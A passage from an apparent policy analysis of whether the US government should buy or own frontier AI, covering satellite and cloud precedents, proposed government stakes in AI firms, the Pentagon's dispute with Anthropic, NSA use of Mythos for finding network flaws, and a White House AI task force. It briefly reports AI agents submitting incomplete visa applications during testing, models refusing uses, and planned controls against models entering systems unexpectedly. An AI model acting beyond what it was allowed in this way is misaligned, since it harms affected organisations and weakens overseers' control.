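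The United States soon found a way to control these images without owning the satellite. When it went to war in Afghanistan in 2001, it did not want others to see Ikonos's pictures of the country. The licence allowed the government to restrict the satellite's use for national security reasons, but the Pentagon's mapping agency instead bought exclusive rights to the images for about two months.

In 2003 President Bush told agencies to rely on commercial satellite images as far as practical. But other customers were not spending enough to support the mapping agency's needs, so the agency helped to fund the satellites it wanted. In 2010 it offered two companies contracts worth up to $7.3 billion over ten years. When budgets tightened, it reduced its support for one of them, GeoEye, which merged with its rival, DigitalGlobe, in 2013. The agency was by far the most important customer, and its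 cut had left it with a single American supplier of the sharpest commercial images. More companies entered the market later, and in 2022 the NRO signed long contracts with three suppliers.

The NRO still owns satellites for the most secret and demanding work, even though the government also buys commercial images, which are useful for mapping and easier to share with allies. Programs to build government-owned satellites can fail. The NRO hired Boeing in 1999 to develop a new generation of satellites, and the government cancelled the optical satellites in 2005 after long delays and billions of dollars in cost overruns.

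### The intelligence agencies' move to commercial clouds

Cloud computing is the most informative precedent for what agencies prefer, because the intelligence agencies already owned data centres and could have kept expanding them, but began renting from companies.

In 2013 the CIA chose Amazon to provide a cloud for the intelligence agencies, under a contract worth up to $600 million over ten years. IBM, whose bid was cheaper, protested, but a federal court ruled for Amazon. Amazon built a separate version of its commercial cloud on a secure government site, with no connection to the public internet. It opened in 2014, and agencies paid for the computing they used.

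Amazon already sold the same kind of service to businesses of every size, and their spending had paid for software that the agencies would otherwise have had to develop alone. The CIA's choice was partly constrained, since the White House had told departments in 2010 to consider cloud services first, and intelligence leaders needed to save money and share data more easily. Still, the CIA chose the market leader over a cheaper bid, which suggests that it valued what commercial customers had helped to pay for.

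The NSA first built its own cloud and shared it with other agencies. It later chose Amazon for a contract worth up to $10 billion, and confirmed the choice in 2022 after Microsoft protested. The NSA has some of the government's best computer engineers and had already built a working cloud, so the contract is good evidence that it preferred to buy at least some of its computing. It has published little about the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing it kept in-house.

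The CIA's contract also produced the dependence that Williamson describes. Several companies had wanted the work in 2013, but Amazon alone held the shared contract for the next seven years. The CIA responded by choosing five companies for the successor contract in November 2020 instead of returning to government data centres.

| | Who owned it | Who operated it | Who else was buying | What changed |
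|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons plants and laboratories | Government | Companies and universities | Nobody for weapons; power companies for uranium fuel | The government sold its enrichment business but kept the weapons sites |
| Reconnaissance satellites | Government | CIA, Air Force and NRO | At first nobody; later map-makers, foreign governments and the media | Congress allowed private satellites, and agencies began buying images as well |
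| Intelligence agencies' computing | Agencies, then partly cloud companies | Agencies and their contractors, then partly cloud companies | Businesses of every size | Commercial clouds became better and agencies needed to save money |

### Where frontier AI fits

In these three precedents, the government owned the technology while it was the only customer, and bought from companies once a commercial market had taken the lead. That is a small sample, and other technologies complicate the pattern. For example, the US Navy is the only customer for American nuclear submarines, but private companies own the two shipyards that build them. Hart and colleagues' theory helps explain the difference, because the Navy can specify and test a submarine before taking possession of it.

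The government also influenced who else could buy. Companies might have built reactors before 1954 or sold detailed satellite images before the 1990s if the law had let them. The lack of a commercial market was therefore partly a result of government ownership, as well as a reason for it.

Frontier AI already has a large commercial market. In 2024, Poneman wrote that the comparison with the atomic bomb soon fails because AI's main developers, intellectual property and investment are all private. He also noted that the Energy Department traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD planned to release new AI chips every year. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Major General Jake Kwon and the researcher Benjamin Jensen argue that AI needs a large network of companies more than it needs secluded scientists, because the mathematics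 behind it is widely known and progress depends on data, chips and refinement. They propose that the Army help build and protect data centres but leave most of the infrastructure to companies.

Williamson's theory suggests that an agency should buy a general-purpose model but own the more specialised parts of the system, or secure them with long contracts. The model is close to a generic product, because the same weights can summarise a report for an officer or a lawyer. Secret data, accredited data centres, military tests and engineers who know an agency's systems are much more specialised. The Pentagon comes fairly close to this division with its proposals to buy its own AI computers and to keep ownership of any classified data that companies use to train models.

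The case for buying would be stronger still if models became almost interchangeable. *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, published in March 2026, claims that this has largely happened, because open-weight models have caught up for most tasks. Much of its argument rests on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a training cost of under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A month after the paper appeared, agencies were seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, which they did not regard as interchangeable with other models.

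Frontier AI differs from satellite imagery and cloud services, which agencies learned to buy. An agency can measure how sharp an image is or how often a cloud service fails, but it is much harder to predict how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. A model may also refuse tasks its developer trained it to refuse, whereas a satellite image is equally useful to any buyer, whatever the seller thinks of the buyer's plans.

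The government could also separate civilian and military uses of nuclear technology more easily than it can with frontier AI. Fuel for an ordinary power station is not enriched enough to make a bomb, so the government could sell the fuel business and keep the weapons. But a bank can use a model like Mythos to find weaknesses in its own software, and the NSA can use the same model to find weaknesses in a foreign network.

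If models became much more dangerous, the government might forbid companies from selling the best ones to anyone else. It would then be the only customer, as it was for nuclear weapons in 1946, and would have to cover the training costs, most of which other customers now pay. The economic case for buying would be much weaker. The government could still hire the AI companies to run the laboratories, as it hired DuPont to run Hanford.

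## How the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies differ

The White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies treated AI companies differently in 2026. President Trump considered having the government take shares in them, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, hoped it would not. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, used a model from Anthropic even though the Pentagon had barred the company. Some of these differences are disagreements, but others arise because the institutions have different jobs.

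### The talks about government shares

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the national security memorandum that directs agencies to buy frontier models from several companies. The same day, he told reporters that the government might take shares in AI developers. *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* (Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary) quotes him describing a deal in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". He was open to putting the shares in a government-run fund that would share some of the profits with the public. He said he had already spoken to the companies about it. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) relays a report that senior officials had held preliminary talks with the companies about buying shares.

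Trump presented the shares as a way to make Americans richer. In the remarks these reporters quote, he did not claim that the shares would give the military better models or more say over their use, although he had just signed a memorandum on those subjects.

The AI companies had already proposed something similar. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested government stakes in the major AI firms to the administration in early 2025, according to a person familiar with the matter whom Dlouhy and colleagues cite. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to share AI-driven growth with the public, and Anthropic had also called for such a fund. According to reports in July, OpenAI could give the US government a 5% stake (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. OpenAI may have wanted to discourage harsh regulation as well as share its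 wealth, since a government that owns shares in a company loses money when it regulates that company harshly.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer a few days before Trump's remarks. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A public fund would hold the shares and distribute the gains. Sanders argued that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth should therefore benefit everyone. Trump said that his voters and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, but Republicans in Congress were sceptical of the bill.

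Sanders and Trump gave similar reasons, but their ideas would give the government very different amounts of control. If the shares carried ordinary votes, owning half of a company's stock would probably let the government choose its directors. A 5 percent holding would give it little more than a dividend and a chance to ask questions.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until earlier in the year, opposed government ownership, warning that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave Americans with a surveillance system like China's. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, argued in a LinkedIn post quoted by Buntz that nobody would trust an American AI company that the US government partly owned. If he is right, a government stake could harm national security as well as sales, because American officials want allies to use American AI rather than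 Chinese AI.

In an interview with TIME on 28 September, Trump said he would not nationalise the leading AI laboratories, Stan reports. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that," and said the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion.

This is the most direct evidence of what the president himself wants. He rejects a takeover but finds shares tempting, mostly as an investment. However, he was improvising an answer to a question he did not raise, and he named no company, price or date.

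### What the Intel stake lets the government do

In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using federal awards it had promised the chipmaker but not yet paid. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that days earlier Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Trump said he then suggested the stake to Tan, who agreed.

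The government got no seat on Intel's board and no special right to see the company's information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent of the company at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

The government cannot use its shares to tell Intel which chips to design, whom to sell to or whom to employ. But the warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories, which is probably the decision that matters most for national security. Intel also makes secure chips for the military under a separate programme with its own obligations.

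A similar stake in Anthropic would not have helped Hegseth in his dispute with the company. The government was able to complain to Anthropic's managers without owning shares, and a stake without board seats would not have let it remove the two restrictions on Claude, obtain the weights or order a version that refused less.

The government may, however, have more influence than its formal rights give it. Trump got the stake after publicly demanding that the chief executive resign, when the government had no votes. Shares add little to the pressure a president can already put on a company through export licences, grants and defence contracts.

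The stake has been very profitable. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, its value rose to as much as $61 billion before a sell-off cut it to roughly $41 billion by October. Trump's figure was therefore close to the peak. Mint counts 43 deals involving shares or warrants in his second term, and cites a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that they cost about $30 billion.

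The government could take a stake in Nvidia next. On 23 November, Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake in the chipmaker but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. CBS News cites a later report that he was considering one. Nvidia is one of the eight companies with agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so a stake would make the government part-owner of one of its own AI suppliers.

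Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that the government should act as a neutral referee when it regulates companies and buys from them. A government with shares in OpenAI but not in Google would gain whenever a Pentagon contract raised OpenAI's value, and Google might then doubt that it could win contracts on merit. Michael wants several suppliers on the same terms, which would be harder to arrange if the government had invested in only one of them.

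### Why the Pentagon bought into mining but not AI

The Pentagon is willing to own stakes in companies in some industries. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earths mine in the United States, at Mountain Pass in California. Rare earths are metals used in the powerful magnets inside missiles, aircraft and drones. Together with a warrant, the shares could give the Pentagon about 15 percent of the company and make it the largest shareholder.

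China dominates rare-earth refining and magnet manufacturing, and in April 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths. Private investors had been slow to finance a rival supply chain, partly because Chinese producers could cut their prices and bankrupt a new plant. The Pentagon therefore invested its own money, guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, and promised that buyers would take everything a planned magnet factory produced in its first decade.

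The Pentagon has made other investments for the same reason. Mint reports that the Pentagon joined private investors in a $2.15 billion deal with Korea Zinc, prompted by American and South Korean fears that China would cut off important materials. It also lent $620 million to Vulcan Elements and $80 million to ReElement Technologies, whose products include materials for magnets.

The leading AI companies have none of these problems, because they are American, several of them compete, and private investors have given them more money than the Pentagon could. The $400 million that could make the Pentagon the largest shareholder in MP Materials would buy 0.04 percent of a company worth $1 trillion. The Pentagon's rare earths investment paid for a supply that might not otherwise have existed, but the AI companies would build their models without its money.

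The Pentagon's main complaint about AI has been that a supplier could refuse certain uses. It did not have that problem when it bought shares in MP Materials, which does not restrict which Air Force aircraft may contain its magnets. Even in rare earths, the price guarantee and the promise of buyers probably did more than the shares to get the new factory built. The shares give taxpayers part of the profit if the plan works.

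| | Government's share | Main purpose given | Control over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials (July 2025) | About 15 percent, including a warrant | A supply of magnets that does not depend on China | Influence as the largest shareholder; separate purchasing commitments |
| Intel (August 2025) | 9.9 percent | Chipmaking in the United States; later also profit | No board seat; votes with the board on most matters |
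| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | 50 percent of three AI companies | Sharing AI's wealth | Potentially decisive, if the shares carry ordinary votes |
| OpenAI's reported offer (July 2026) | 5 percent | Sharing AI's wealth, going by OpenAI's public proposal | Probably little |
| Trump's remarks on AI companies (June and September 2026) | Not specified | Sharing AI's wealth; profit | Not specified |

The MP Materials deal had recently shown that the Pentagon would buy shares when it saw a reason to. Michael was already its technology chief at the time, so his opposition to AI stakes suggests that he saw no such reason in AI. He might change his mind if a leading AI company ran short of money or if only one American developer remained at the frontier, because AI would then resemble rare earths more closely. Mint's analysts say that many of the government's equity deals rest on untested legal authority,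 so a court could still rule out such stakes.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. On 19 April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using the company's most powerful model. One source said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. It named 12 of them, not including the NSA.

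Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios story it covered in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). Current and former officials later gave a fuller account to the New York Times, whose article The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

NSA officials argued that they needed Mythos to protect the Pentagon's own systems, but the government also had an offensive reason to keep the model. It was testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, and one senior official who had recently left said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". Another former official said that "panic set in" when the administration realised it had shut itself out of what might be a powerful cyberweapon.

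The department let the NSA use Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test American defences and look for weak points in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It still did not allow the use of Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code.

This compromise is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's argument in court that Anthropic might sabotage its products, because searching for holes in the military's defences is a very sensitive job to give to a model from an untrustworthy company. The NSA may have reduced the danger by keeping the model away from systems in daily use, but more likely its officials did not share Michael's view of the risk. In May, a Times reporter asked Michael whether Anthropic could do anything to return to favour. He answered, "not at the Department of War", although the NSA is part of that department.

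The Air Force was inconsistent too. In mid-July it told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them they did not have to do so for now. A Pentagon official called the change temporary and said the order to remove Anthropic across the department was absolute.

White House officials also disagreed with one another. Axios reported that some people in the administration wanted the dispute to end so they could use Anthropic's tools. On 17 April, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sources expected the next steps to focus on how departments other than the Pentagon could use Mythos.

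The NSA's behaviour shows that it cared more about having the best model for its work than about supporting the Pentagon in a contract dispute. It is weaker evidence about whether the NSA would rather buy or own a model. Even an agency that wanted its own would have fought to keep Mythos, since it had nothing as good to use in the meantime.

### The CIA and dependence on one supplier

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, drew a different lesson from the dispute with Anthropic. When he announced on 9 April that the CIA would use several suppliers, he warned against thinking that "a single company possesses a significant advantage over others", according to a secondhand account in Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026).

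Earlier in the week of Ellis's remarks, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Defense One notes that Ellis did not mention the announcement, although intelligence officials and their suppliers were already discussing what such a model would mean for cyber operations. NSA officials defended their use of Mythos by arguing that one company did have a significant advantage.

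Both agencies may have been right about their own work. Ellis was talking mainly about AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft judgments, edit for clarity and check reports against the agency's standards. Several companies' models can do that well, but at the time few if any others could match Mythos at finding software flaws. The CIA also runs cyber operations and had recently made its cyber intelligence centre a full mission centre, so Ellis's advice might not suit every part of his own agency. He may also have been warning suppliers not to make demands.

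CIA Director John Ratcliffe made a stronger claim than his deputy about what AI can do, calling its capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He was comparing their power, not suggesting that the government should own the most powerful AI as it owns every American nuclear weapon. His agency's published plan is to buy AI from several companies.

### Government reviews of new models

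The NSA can also learn about the best models through its role in the voluntary reviews that Trump created by executive order on 2 June, which take place up to 30 days before a model's release. Under the order, the NSA decides which systems are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Reviewers look for flaws that the developer can fix before release. The order also calls for a clearinghouse where the government and companies can find and fix software vulnerabilities together.

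The companies helped to keep the order mild. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with a review period of 90 days. Buntz reports that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks phoned him to argue that the delay from reviews would help China. The version he signed in June made the reviews shorter and voluntary.

In August, officials called in executives from the largest AI developers and told them that the government would review new models to check whether they could help make biological weapons, break into classified systems or attack the networks that control nuclear weapons. In practice, companies may feel they have little choice but to agree, because refusing would be awkward for any company that sells to the government.

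In June the administration also barred foreigners, including some of the engineers who had helped create Mythos, from using it. It lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation. During the ban, the government decided who could use and work on a private company's product, even though it owned no shares in the company.

An agency reviewing a model before release gets temporary access and can ask for fixes, but it cannot keep the model or adapt it for spying. The NSA is unusual because it is also a customer. An agency that sees each new model before release and can then buy the ones it wants has less need to own a developer, though it still could not make a company build something new.

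### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". It reports to him and Wiles, and its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists Michael among the members, along with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent.

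The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the group's charter is to review AI's risks and opportunities, existing laws, and how the government should respond to threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. The group is also supposed to avoid overregulation that would stifle innovation and competition.

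The task force adopted the charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The conservative outlet RedState reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the task force, at its first meeting, asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biological security and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and the control of AI models and accountability for them.

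In a television interview on 17 October, Clayton said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He was considering mandatory incident reports, and gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing. Officials told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a similar warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

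Holding developers responsible for harm is easier if they are separate from the government. If the government owned them, it would share responsibility for the harm and would have to investigate its own laboratories. Clayton's other comparison, to aviation, also assumes private companies. He told CNBC that the government had promoted both aviation and safety when aircraft arrived, and that it would do the same with AI. The US government regulates private aircraft manufacturers and airlines and buys many aircraft, but it does not own the companies.

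On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. All six had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the meeting set for carrying out the accord.

- By 31 December 2026, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It would also announce a process for controls to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
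- By 31 January 2027, each company would have minimum standards for those controls. It would also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it was keeping to the accord.

The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the board committees are the companies' own. The government only agrees the dates and asks about progress. The June memorandum gives agencies much more control over the models they buy, since an agency can end a supplier's contract. Clayton's group might recommend binding rules in February, and its published mandate does not rule out recommending public ownership, but it has so far worked on supervising private companies.

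Anthropic's presence at the meeting shows how much the government's bodies differ. Less than two weeks earlier, Michael had said the company was still a supply-chain risk. Yet the task force he belongs to was treating it as a partner in AI safety, with the same standing as OpenAI and Google.

### What Congress has put in the defence bills

Congress passes a defence authorisation act each year to set policy for the Pentagon and authorise its spending. Madeline Field's 2026 War on the Rocks article on the FY2027 bills, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the department. These acts are therefore better evidence of what Congress wants than of what the Pentagon wants.

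Congress favoured buying in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It tightened the commercial-products rule and did not ask the Pentagon to build AGI. It also told the department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, which must consider systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, and propose how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern them.

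Lawmakers continued in this direction in their fiscal 2027 bills. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee approved a framework for getting AI models onto the Pentagon's platforms faster, including through quicker security approval. This would mainly help the Pentagon use models that companies have already made. The committee also wanted a programme to record and fix AI failures and vulnerabilities in development, purchasing or use.

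The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill concentrates on how the military would use AI. It directs the Pentagon to create a common system for deploying AI agents and lets it set up a separate military command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. An agency could run either with purchased models.

Both bills would authorise about $1.15 trillion. Neither includes the $350 billion that the administration hoped to get through reconciliation, some of which is for the Pentagon's own AI computers. Lawmakers left the whole $350 billion to that separate process, so its absence from the bills does not show that they opposed the computers.

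MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The Senate was still stalled after a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. Democrats had objected over Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget, not over AI. None of the AI provisions described here would have the Pentagon train a frontier model or take over a company that does. Sanders's bill was the proposal in Congress that would have transferred ownership on a large scale, and he justified it by the distribution of wealth rather than military needs.
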